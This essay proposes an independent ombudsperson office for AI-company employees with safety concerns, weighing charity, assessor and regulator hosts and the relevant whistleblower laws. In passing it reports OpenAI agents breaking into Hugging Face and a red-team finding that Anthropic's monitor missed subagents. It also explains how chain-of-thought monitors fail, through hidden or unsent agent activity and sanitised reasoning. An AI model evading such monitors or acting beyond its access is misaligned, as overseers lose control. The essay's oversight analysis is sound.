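An agreement among companies could give the office the most power. Every company would accept the same terms, so none would need to fear being the only one to open its files to outsiders. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has already agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. That promise is general, and an agreement founding the office would have to be much more specific. It would also be slow to negotiate, and the least willing company could weaken the terms for everyone. It might also attract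 few companies, as happened with the railroads' confidential reporting system.

A charity could start with one company. The company would recognize it by releasing staff from confidentiality when they spoke to the charity, promising not to punish them for it, and naming a director who had to answer the charity's questions. OpenAI could do part of this with a short amendment, because its policy already lets staff approach government authorities without telling the company first. But the charity might end up with different rights at each company and have to explain them to every caller. It could reduce this problem by offering all companies one standard text and publishing any changes they insisted on.

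An unrecognised charity can open without anyone's permission. Third Opinion, AIWI's advice service, operates without any right to see a company's records. But an employee who gives such a charity confidential details may break her contract, and the federal bill that Bullock and Arnold favour would not protect her for reporting to a watchdog group. The company can also ignore the charity's questions.

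The best approach is probably to found the office as a charity and then seek recognition from companies on standard terms. If a company later withdrew, the office would lose access to that company's files but could still advise its employees. An office that existed only under the companies' agreement might close when the agreement ended.

### Psst, and the value of a second account

Psst, a nonprofit for people with concerns about technology companies, holds partial accounts from insiders and matches them. Suppose one engineer knows that her company skipped a test, and a colleague on another team knows that an executive had asked for an earlier launch. Each account makes a weak case by itself, but together they suggest why the company skipped the test, and neither person has to come forward alone.

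Psst can match people's accounts and help them decide what to do with the information, but as an outside nonprofit it can't make a company open its files. Matching accounts are also weaker evidence than they look, because two people may be repeating the same rumour. In the dispute over Microsoft's Bing test in India, matching accounts could have shown that several OpenAI employees believed the same story, but not whether it was true.

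Matching also requires enough reports, and time for them to arrive. If employees across the industry raised ten serious concerns a year, most would never be matched, and an employee warning about the next day's release couldn't wait for a match. A shared office could still use matching if it let each reporter choose whether the office should hold her report until a matching one arrived or act on it immediately.

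### Industry bodies

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI companies, seems like a natural host because its members already work together on safety. The Forum publications that Charnock and colleagues cite give companies guidance on outside evaluation and on technical limits on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. These publications don't provide a channel for employees. The Forum may have one elsewhere in its work, so anyone planning an office should ask whether it accepts reports from individuals and what it would do with a report against a member.

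Even if the Forum agreed to take such reports, its members would be the companies that employees were complaining about. It would therefore be more useful as a place to negotiate the founding agreement than as the office's host.

The AI Evaluator Forum has published minimum conditions for outside assessments, under which evaluators keep control of their reports and avoid payments that depend on the result. An ombudsperson could use similar conditions, but the Forum's conditions govern the relationship between an evaluator and a company and don't cover employees with concerns.

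### The pledges to let assessors in

Embedded assessors are the nearest thing to an outside body with access to several companies. They are outside evaluators who get continuing access to a company's models, tools or staff, usually while working in its offices. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The employee found that the system missed the work of subagents, the helpers to which an agent delegates tasks. Anthropic fixed the fault within a day of the discovery.

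The second assessment, in July and August, was harder. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators spent six days on site instead of the planned two. They couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. An ombudsperson's office handling one case of that size would need a large reserve, or a company willing to pay for the computing without controlling the inquiry.

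In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside team with ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of internal risk staff. Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Either promise, if the company kept it in full, would give outsiders much of what an independent office needs to check a concern.

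OpenAI announced its first program on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organizations:

- Apollo Research will study whether models try to subvert the methods meant to control them. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that departs from what the developers intended, in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it.
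- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire will examine the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

This falls well short of the September promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. That omission matters a great deal for an ombudsperson, because violations of those practices are among the things employees are most likely to report.

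### Who may talk to an assessor

OpenAI restricts which of its employees the assessors can talk to. Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has authorized, although it can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Transluce also has access only to researchers OpenAI has approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging tool.

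The most important rule here covers employees who approach an assessor themselves. According to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story carried by WXPR, if someone OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. If an engineer noticed that a monitor was skipping some of the traffic it should check and mentioned this to an Apollo researcher in the corridor, he would have to stop her and bring in the company. Even if he could withhold her name, the subject and timing might identify her.

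OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to employees not on the approved list. It also said assessors have a process for getting company statements about things they learn informally. A company spokesperson added that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that OpenAI expects the relationships to deepen.

The reply partly addresses the complaint about research access, because an assessor who finds she needs to speak to a particular engineer can request a meeting. It doesn't help an engineer who wants to raise a concern without her employer knowing, because the request would alert OpenAI.

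Apollo also can't publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something. This rule is reasonable for a scientific assessment, where a stray remark by one employee shouldn't become a finding. An ombudsperson should also be reluctant to publish an unchecked remark, but she must be free to receive it in confidence and follow it up.

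Employees may also be cautious because OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who, according to Mowshowitz, had been closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation. He writes that the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators. OpenAI may have had good reason to fire them, but colleagues who can't see the evidence could reasonably hesitate to tell an assessor anything OpenAI hasn't cleared.

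### What *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have much freer contact with staff. Evaluators would have the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, who study whether models do what their developers intend. They could interview staff, send them questionnaires, attend important meetings and read relevant messaging channels. A company would grant requests for more information unless it gave the evaluators a specific reason for refusing.

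They expect these conversations to reveal things that formal documents leave out, including gaps that staff see in safety systems. They also suggest asking technical staff whether current alignment methods will still work in three, six and twelve months. This gives worried employees a chance to speak without having to file a complaint.

Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may tell evaluators about concerns they have not raised with management. They list this among the risks of information reaching outsiders in ways the company can't control, although these concerns are among those an ombudsperson would most want to hear. They also expect some employees to censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluators can't see. Both effects are plausible and could occur together, so evaluators could hear more confidences in private while seeing less in official channels.

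Charnock and colleagues' whistleblowing proposal covers the evaluators. An evaluator who reasonably believes there is a serious safety risk or wrongdoing should be able to tell the relevant authorities without retaliation from the AI company or her own organization. The assessment agreement should preserve any whistleblowing rights she has, make exceptions to her duty of confidentiality, and protect her from reprisals. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that this could increase the company's legal risk, and that it is hard to define what an evaluator may report. They recommend a separate escalation procedure for the assessment's findings.

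These protections would fill part of the gap that AIWI found in Grassley's bill, which does not cover outside evaluators. An employee who talked to the evaluator would still have to rely on her own legal rights and her company's promises. If the evaluator passed on what she had said, the law might protect the evaluator but not the employee.

### Why an assessor is a poor ombudsperson

An assessor needs the company's goodwill to do its work. On September 29, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that meaningful tests required the same access as an employee. Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted considerably less. That was probably sensible, since limited access may produce valuable research and lead to fuller access, and Apollo secured the right to explain the limits publicly. But an employee with a concern needs someone who can displease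 the company and still do their job.

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI approves its staff and decides whether it gets further access, and that control is a bigger issue than money. The two organizations plan a larger assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. If an employee brought Transluce a damaging allegation in the last week of the pilot, pursuing it could put that assessment at risk. Transluce might pursue it anyway, but the employee couldn't know that in advance.

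An ombudsperson also can't agree the scope of her work in advance, because she learns what the concern is only when an employee calls. Apollo, by contrast, agreed with OpenAI beforehand which claims it would test, on which models and over what periods. An ombudsperson must still be available after a six-week pilot has ended, and she owes confidentiality to the caller as well as to the company. An employee may even tell her that an assessor's published report was wrong. If that assessor also ran the office, it would be investigating itself.

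Some of Transluce's terms are still worth copying. It can take disputes over access or redactions directly to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. It will publish which access requests OpenAI refused. A shared office could ask for the same rights to escalate disputes and publish refusals, provided its list of refused requests didn't reveal who had complained.

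The two roles could also support each other. An assessor that can't discuss an employee's concern could give her the office's contact details before she shares any specifics. The office could then ask the assessor to include the suspect monitor in a routine round of tests, much as nuclear inspectors can check a pump without revealing that anyone complained. The assessor would need to be free to choose its own tests across a broad area. Under OpenAI's present terms, the company could infer from a request to examine something outside the agreed scope where to look for the person who raised the concern.

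## Option three: an office at an AI safety institute or regulator

A government could also host the office and require companies by law to cooperate with it, whereas a company can withdraw from a contract or ignore a charity. Proposals for a government host often fail to distinguish technical institutes from regulators. A technical institute has staff who can test models, and it usually works with companies by agreement. A regulator can demand documents and penalize companies that withhold them, though its staff may know less about the models.

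### What an institute could do with a report

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are technical institutes. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Its budget is small; the spending package before Congress in January 2026 allowed it up to $10 million (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). An inquiry like the one into the Hugging Face break-in, which used $400,000 of computing credits, would take 4 percent of that.

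An institute that already tests a company's models could check some concerns quietly. If an employee says that her company has understated how well a model can plan cyberattacks, the institute can run its own test without mentioning her. The institute would struggle to check a claim that an executive had read the result and ignored it. It would need internal messages, which the company is free to withhold, and if it pressed for them it might lose access to the next model.

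It is unclear whether either institute takes reports from individual employees. Their testing agreements are with the companies and don't give employees a way to speak to the institute privately. Anyone proposing either one as a host should ask whether it accepts such reports, who reads them, and whether those people also negotiate access with the companies.

The law may not protect an employee who goes to an institute. US trade-secret law lets her share confidential information with a federal official only to report suspected lawbreaking, as LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains, so it doesn't protect her if she reports a test result that is dangerous but legal. Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 does cover reports of a danger to health or safety, but it sets stricter conditions for reports to an outside body that isn't on the government's list of "prescribed persons"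 for that subject. Britain could make reporting to its institute safer by adding the institute to that list, if it isn't there already.

### The EU's whistleblower tool

The EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, has the most developed government channel for AI employees. The European Commission, the office's parent body, opened the channel in November 2025 (Law Society of Ireland, *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*, 2025). It is open to people with a professional connection to a company that provides either these models or AI systems that the office supervises. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies.

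Suppose an engineer in a company's Dublin office believes the company told the Commission about two security incidents when there were four. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, she can write in any EU language, attach documents and leave out her name. A secure inbox lets her follow the report's progress and answer questions while remaining anonymous. The AI Office could ask her which logs show the two unreported incidents. Under its aviation reporting system, NASA can't ask a pilot follow-up questions after returning the identification strip.

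The office could then act on her answer. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to send AI companies legally binding requests for information, and it sent the first on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Each request must include a deadline and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the office may evaluate the model. The office could check the engineer's claim by asking the company for a dated list of every incident since April, which wouldn't reveal that anyone had made the claim.

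Such requests are already part of the office's work. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and how the companies had changed their practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). An insider's report would be most valuable at the time of such a request, because the insider might know which questions a company could answer truthfully while leaving out the worst of what happened.

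The tool accepts reports of harmful practices and other violations of the AI Act, but not general worries about AI. Violations can include failures to manage serious risks, because the act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce them. Releasing the model in Bullock and Arnold's cyberattack case may not break US law, but it could well breach this European requirement.

The AI Office's other complaints tool is a poor substitute. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that members of the public can use it, but that they must identify themselves and that it excludes complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers. An outsider with a concern about a frontier model will therefore usually need an insider to report it.

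For its first eight months, the tool offered secrecy but no legal protection. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes a Commission notice warning that people who broke a non-disclosure agreement by reporting had no protection against retaliation until August 2, 2026. Since then, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered these reports. The directive protects the reporter's identity, forbids reprisals and makes the employer prove that a dismissal or pay cut was unrelated to the report, according to Digital Magazin's *Whistleblower & KI-Sicherheit*. It doesn't protect someone who breaks into a computer system to get evidence, and it may not cover a researcher who has no contract with the company.

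Most frontier AI employees work in the United States, where the directive probably won't help them. It works through the laws and courts of EU countries, so an engineer dismissed in San Francisco would normally have to rely on American law. The American immunity for revealing trade secrets covers reports to federal, state and local officials, but not to European officials. She can use the tool anonymously from California, but if her employer identifies her, she could be worse off than if she had told an American agency.

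The Commission's page on the tool gives no usage figures, so outsiders can't tell whether insiders trust the channel or whether any report led to one of the requests for information. Staffing is also a concern. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the office's powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That may be enough to read ten serious reports a year, but the same unit has to examine the models of every large provider. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, civil society groups and researchers complain that the act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims.

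### Whom US employees may tell under state law

Judging by the published laws, no American state has a comparable inbox for AI employees. The states instead protect people who reach an official on their own. The four most important statutes differ in what they protect.

| State law | What an employee may report | Outside recipients |
|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower statute | A suspected violation of any law or regulation | Government agencies |
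| California's SB 53 | A catastrophic danger from a frontier company's activities, or a violation of the act itself | The state attorney general or a federal authority |
| New York's general labor law | A suspected violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | Public bodies |
| Illinois's general whistleblower statute | A suspected violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public | Government agencies |

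SB 53 is the only one of the four written for frontier AI, but it has the highest threshold. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to Tech Policy Press. LawAI criticized an earlier version of the bill for covering only certain kinds of harm. A tester who found that a model gave excellent advice on using conventional explosives for terrorism would probably have had no protection under that version, even if her company had lied about the test.

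An employee on a product team, whom SB 53's whistleblower protection may not cover, could sometimes use California's older whistleblower statute instead. SB 53 requires large frontier companies to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A company that fails to do either breaks state law, and the older statute protects any employee who reports that failure to a government agency.

SB 53's reference to "a federal authority" also seems broad enough to include CAISI, even though the center is not a regulator. The phrase does not cover the British institute, the EU AI Office or an independent charity. From 2027, the state attorney general must publish an anonymized yearly summary of reports from covered employees, which should give the public its first official count.

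According to Tech Policy Press, New York is the exception to the rule that states protect only reports of lawbreaking. LawAI's account suggests that Illinois is another, since its statute protects anyone who believes in good faith that her employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger." Both states' laws are better suited than California's to a danger that breaks no rule. But most frontier companies are headquartered in California, so relatively few of their employees could use the New York or Illinois law.

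### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Grassley's bill, S.1792 in the Senate and H.R.3460 in the House, would give employees in every state the same federal protection. It covers reports of federal violations, security weaknesses, and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. Employees could report outside the company to the attorney general, regulatory and law enforcement agencies, and any member or committee of Congress, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026). They could also report inside the company to someone with authority to investigate.

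CAISI does not clearly belong on that list. It neither regulates nor enforces the law, so the bill might not cover an employee who told CAISI about a dangerous model. Congress could settle the question by naming CAISI in the bill. Until it does, the employee would be safer telling a member of Congress, who could ask CAISI for technical help.

An employee bringing a claim would have to show only that her report contributed to the company's decision to punish her. She could win her job back with twice her lost pay, and the company could not use a contract to make her give up these rights. She would generally have six years to file, compared with 180 days for a nuclear worker who goes to the Department of Labor.

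Gitau and colleagues support the bill but find a serious flaw in the words "failure to appropriately respond," which no comparable federal law contains. The employee would have to show both that the danger was real and that the company's response was inadequate, and the bill doesn't define an adequate response. In Bullock and Arnold's case, the company added safeguards, so it could argue that it had responded appropriately and that the employee who reported the model had no protection. Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase, and they are right, because the employee is usually complaining about the quality of the company's response.

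They also want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws. As written, it would not protect a researcher who reported that her company was breaking SB 53 unless she could also point to a danger or a federal violation. They would fine companies that retaliate up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $500 million for each violation, whereas double pay for one engineer would be a negligible expense.

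The bill forbids retaliation but creates no office. Bullock and Arnold note with approval that it puts no other duty on companies. Nobody in government would have to read an employee's report, investigate it or tell her what happened. LawAI wants any federal law to add a hotline or a designated office, as Congress did for railroad workers when it told an agency to set up a reporting process. It argues that an office would give employees an obvious place to go and could reassure companies about their secrets. In 2025 it suggested the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security for the role, provided the bureau continued to collect sensitive information from frontier developers. This addition would take the bill beyond protection from retaliation and bring it closer to what the 2024 signers wanted.

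In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. It was still pending on November 5 (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). The November elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

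The bill's prospects afterwards are reasonable but not certain. It has sponsors in both parties. Chris Coons, a Democrat, joined Grassley in offering nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress was still negotiating at the start of December. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and won a House seat in November, has called for federal protection of AI whistleblowers. But a Democratic Congress will need a Republican president's signature, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

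### Federal drafts that would displace state laws

Whistleblower protection for AI employees is also part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. The draft would also require safety frameworks, audits twice a year and reports of serious incidents. It pairs these measures with a three-year block on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said in a summary that the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

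The draft would give CAISI $300 million over three years, about ten times its current yearly maximum, and put it in charge of oversight, which would make it much more like a regulator. The Commerce Secretary would appoint its director (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it would displace so much state law.

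A coalition of whistleblower groups had rejected this kind of trade the previous December. In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), they supported Grassley's bill but refused to accept it in exchange for ending state authority over AI. Their reasoning is sound because most whistleblower law protects people who report violations, so an employee loses protection when the rule she would have cited disappears. California's general statute would still exist but would have fewer AI rules to apply to. The agency receiving her report would also have less reason to act.

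In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. The draft also protects whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). It would displace SB 53 and the frontier laws of New York and Illinois. Only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a dangerous model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would not have to defer to the department or to outside evaluators. Anthropic said it would revise the draft after strong criticism from safety advocates (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

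Both proposals have since shifted toward letting states keep stricter laws. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the June draft, to preserve state laws stricter than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. In a November 30 proposal described in InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Dario Amodei also called for federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. If Congress follows either proposal, employees could keep their state protections and gain a federal one.

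### Would employees trust the government?

Many employees would hesitate to contact such an office, because they find officials intimidating, as Saunders reportedly did, or doubt that the government would understand their concern. An anonymous inbox makes contact less intimidating, because an employee can stop replying whenever she likes. An independent advice service could also help her decide whether to write. But neither can make officials competent, so an agency that wants reports should show publicly, with identifying details removed, that it has understood and acted on earlier ones.

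The risk of political direction is a stronger objection, at least in the United States. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). CAISI is part of the same department. An Anthropic employee with a real but limited concern could reasonably fear that officials would use her report against the company for reasons unrelated to safety.

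An agency can also be too friendly to companies. The New York Times reported that Commerce agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, for suspected chip smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Even if it did, the story might discourage someone from reporting a powerful AI company to that department.

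The best reply is to let employees report to more than one official. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, who thinks some officials are hostile enough to Anthropic to misuse their discretion, argues that control over dangerous models should not depend on one agency and one court. He would leave more power with the states, or at least let state attorneys general bring cases in the federal court. The same reasoning applies to employees' reports. Grassley's bill lets employees report to any member of Congress, in either party, and SB 53 lets them report to California's attorney general, who does not answer to the president. Several recipients could duplicate each other's work, or each assume that another was handling the case, but a single office that stays silent is a greater danger.

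How quickly a regulator can act depends partly on its legal powers. The AI Office sent its first requests for information 27 days after gaining its powers, and in November the Commission was still asking about incidents from the summer. Under Anthropic's draft, an order to stop a model would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its whole case again to renew it. The FRONTIER Act would allow a faster response by letting the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use by emergency order if it posed "an imminent catastrophic risk." Even so, an official could act on a warning received the day before a release only if someone with technical knowledge read it that day. A regulator that relied on an institute for advice would need the institute to agree that its testers would answer within hours.

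The most serious problem for staff on visas is that they can lose the right to stay in the country if they are dismissed. A worker on the most common US visa for skilled employees usually has at most 60 days to find another sponsor or change status. Grassley's bill could eventually award her double pay and her old job, but by then she might have had to leave. Gitau and colleagues point out that the bill also doesn't stop an employer from using her immigration status against her. They propose forbidding this, presuming retaliation if the employer acts within 90 days of her report, and letting her obtain an order for relief before the case ends.

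Those changes would protect her from her employer, but she may also fear the government, which would receive her report and decides whether to renew her visa. Congress could forbid immigration authorities from seeing or using reports about AI safety. Until it does, a foreign employee has good reason to speak first to an independent lawyer, who can approach the agency for her without naming her.

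## Staffing the office with people who can judge the claims

Whoever hosts the office, its staff must include someone who can tell whether a technical claim is true. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) records the Senate hearing at which Saunders testified. Senator Dick Durbin, who called himself a liberal arts lawyer, asked how a government could regulate AI without a team that nearly matched the industry's. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, listed technical expertise in government among six basic measures she wanted.

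In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, the best-practice guide AIWI published in July, Ganz and Koch (2026) say that agencies receiving AI disclosures must have enough technical expertise to evaluate them, or "ready access" to it. They warn that agencies without it may respond weakly and undermine the law. They don't define "ready", but a fair test would be whether the office can name a specialist for each common kind of claim and have that specialist start reading within a day.

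The office needs expertise even to decide whether to open a case, because someone who doesn't know computer security can't easily tell whether a security engineer's belief is reasonable.

### A test too weak to find the danger

Saunders told the senators that OpenAI had repeatedly put speed ahead of rigorous testing and that he saw a real risk it would miss dangerous capabilities in future models. Suppose a tester comes to the office because her company has reported that a new model rarely completes a set of hacking tasks, and she thinks the team barely tried to get it to succeed.

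The result of such a test depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. Testers can give the model software tools, more time and more attempts, or retrain it so that it stops refusing. The number of attempts matters because an attacker who can see which attempt worked needs only one success. A model that succeeds in 5 percent of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 40 percent of the time, if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).

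The evidence for the tester's claim is in the test's settings and full transcripts, which a summary usually leaves out. An evaluation researcher would check which version of the model the team tested, how many attempts it allowed, whether the tools worked and whether refusals counted as failures, then repeat part of the test with stronger settings. A hacking specialist would judge whether the additional successes would matter in a real attack. If they would, the tester was right. If the score hardly changes, the tester's claim is weaker, though a better test might still find more successes.

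A competent generalist could conclude from the low score that the model is harmless, without noticing that half the failures were refusals an attacker could get around. He could also overreact to the repeat test if the model succeeded only because someone gave it hints no attacker would have.

### A security hole that lets staff copy a model

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. When an engineer reports that hundreds of colleagues could copy the weights, the office needs to establish whether that is true, even if nobody has done so.

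A security engineer who knows the company's type of cloud system would check the permissions in force, the limits on data leaving the network and the history of changes to both. She would get the best evidence by using an ordinary employee's account, with the company's consent, to try to copy a harmless file with the same protection as the weights out of the network. Success would confirm the security hole, but if the system stopped her, she would still have to check whether the company had repaired the hole after the report. The office should never ask the employee who made the report to try this herself.

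A generalist would probably ask for the list of people allowed to read the files containing the model's weights. A list of twenty names is reassuring, but five hundred engineers may be able to run programs through a shared account that can read the same files. Access logs with no sign of theft prove little if they don't record reads made through that account. But permission to read the weights doesn't always mean someone could move such large files out of the building unnoticed.

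### A monitor that no longer shows what an agent is doing

Companies often use one AI model to monitor another. The monitor reads what an agent does and its chain of thought, the text the agent writes before acting. Monitoring can fail because the monitor never receives some of the activity, which is the fault METR found at Anthropic in March. It can also fail because the chain of thought stops reflecting how the agent decides. Training may have taught the agent to write harmless-looking text, or a new design may do more of its reasoning in internal numbers that people can't read.

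Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in the autumn, says he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. He believes OpenAI fired him for these warnings, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In a reply reproduced in Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company's research leaders called monitorability a core part of their research and pointed to tests they had published.

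Those publications show that OpenAI studies the problem, but not whether its monitor works on a particular new model. A specialist in AI control, the study of how to catch and contain misbehaving models, could test this. In a sealed test environment, she would have agents do things the monitor should flag, count how many it catches, and compare the result with the previous model's. She would then repeat the test with the working text hidden from the monitor, to see whether the text helps it catch more.

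An engineer would also have to compare the company's complete record of agent activity with what reached the monitor. If only 60 percent of bad actions reach the monitor and it catches 95 percent of those, it catches 57 percent overall.

Generalists are likely to mistake pages of sensible reasoning from an AI agent for an honest record. They might also take a drop in alerts as good news, although a monitor that has stopped detecting problems raises fewer alerts too. And they could assume that strange or garbled text means the agent is hiding something, which the text alone doesn't show.

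### Where to find the specialists

Few people could judge all three claims, so the office will probably have to combine several sources of expertise.

Permanent staff are most useful when time is short. They can start the same day, already know the office's rules on secrecy, and remember what another company said about a similar problem. But a small office can't employ a specialist in every subject it might need, such as the biology of dangerous viruses.

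A vetted panel can fill those gaps. The office would check its members and have them sign confidentiality terms in advance, then pay them a retainer to answer within a fixed time. Without the retainer, a panel could be as slow as the volunteers in AIWI's example, who took three weeks. Evidence from ordinary workplaces suggests that using outsiders takes longer. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC 2025) surveyed 134 companies and found that those that outsourced some investigations averaged 62 days for each one, against 40 for the rest. After allowing for company size, it found no significant difference in how often the two groups confirmed a report. Companies may send their hardest cases outside, so the comparison doesn't show that outsiders are worse.

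An AI safety institute could lend the office a tester for perhaps a year. She would already know how to test frontier models and handle dangerous results. However, her institute may depend on the accused company for access to its next model, and she will want to go back to her job. The office should therefore have sole authority over her casework, forbid her to discuss it with her institute, and keep her off any case about a model she has tested. Institutes may also refuse to lend people. Two testers would be more than 5 percent of the 36-person EU unit that evaluates models.

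Former employees know things no outsider does, such as which log records a certain kind of failure, but their old contracts may prevent them from using that knowledge. Some Google DeepMind staff in Britain have contracts that forbid them to criticize the company for life, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. A Google executive told staff in October that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and Google has removed the lifelong restriction for new hires, but existing contracts haven't changed. British law voids such a clause where it would stop a protected disclosure. That protection may not cover an expert who critically assesses somebody else's report, so the office should get a written release from her former employer before she starts.

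Qualified experts may also be in a public dispute with the company they would investigate, as the three researchers OpenAI fired are. Korbak and Mikita Balesni were lead authors of an influential paper on monitoring chains of thought, according to a comment quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, so few people are better qualified to judge a claim about a failing monitor. But OpenAI accuses the three of mishandling sensitive information and is very unlikely to give them access to its logs. It would also attack any finding they made against it. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they say they acted within the working norms of the time. Even if they are right, the office should use them to explain how monitors fail in general and have someone else judge whether OpenAI's monitor has failed.

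AI models could do some of the reading. Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code and had it review the company's own risk report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A model can search a million log entries for the ones a specialist should see. The office shouldn't use the accused company's model for this, especially not when the claim is that the model hides what it does. A competitor's model would also be a poor choice if the office had to send the competitor confidential files. An open model running on the office's own computers avoids both problems, though it may be less capable.

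### Pay

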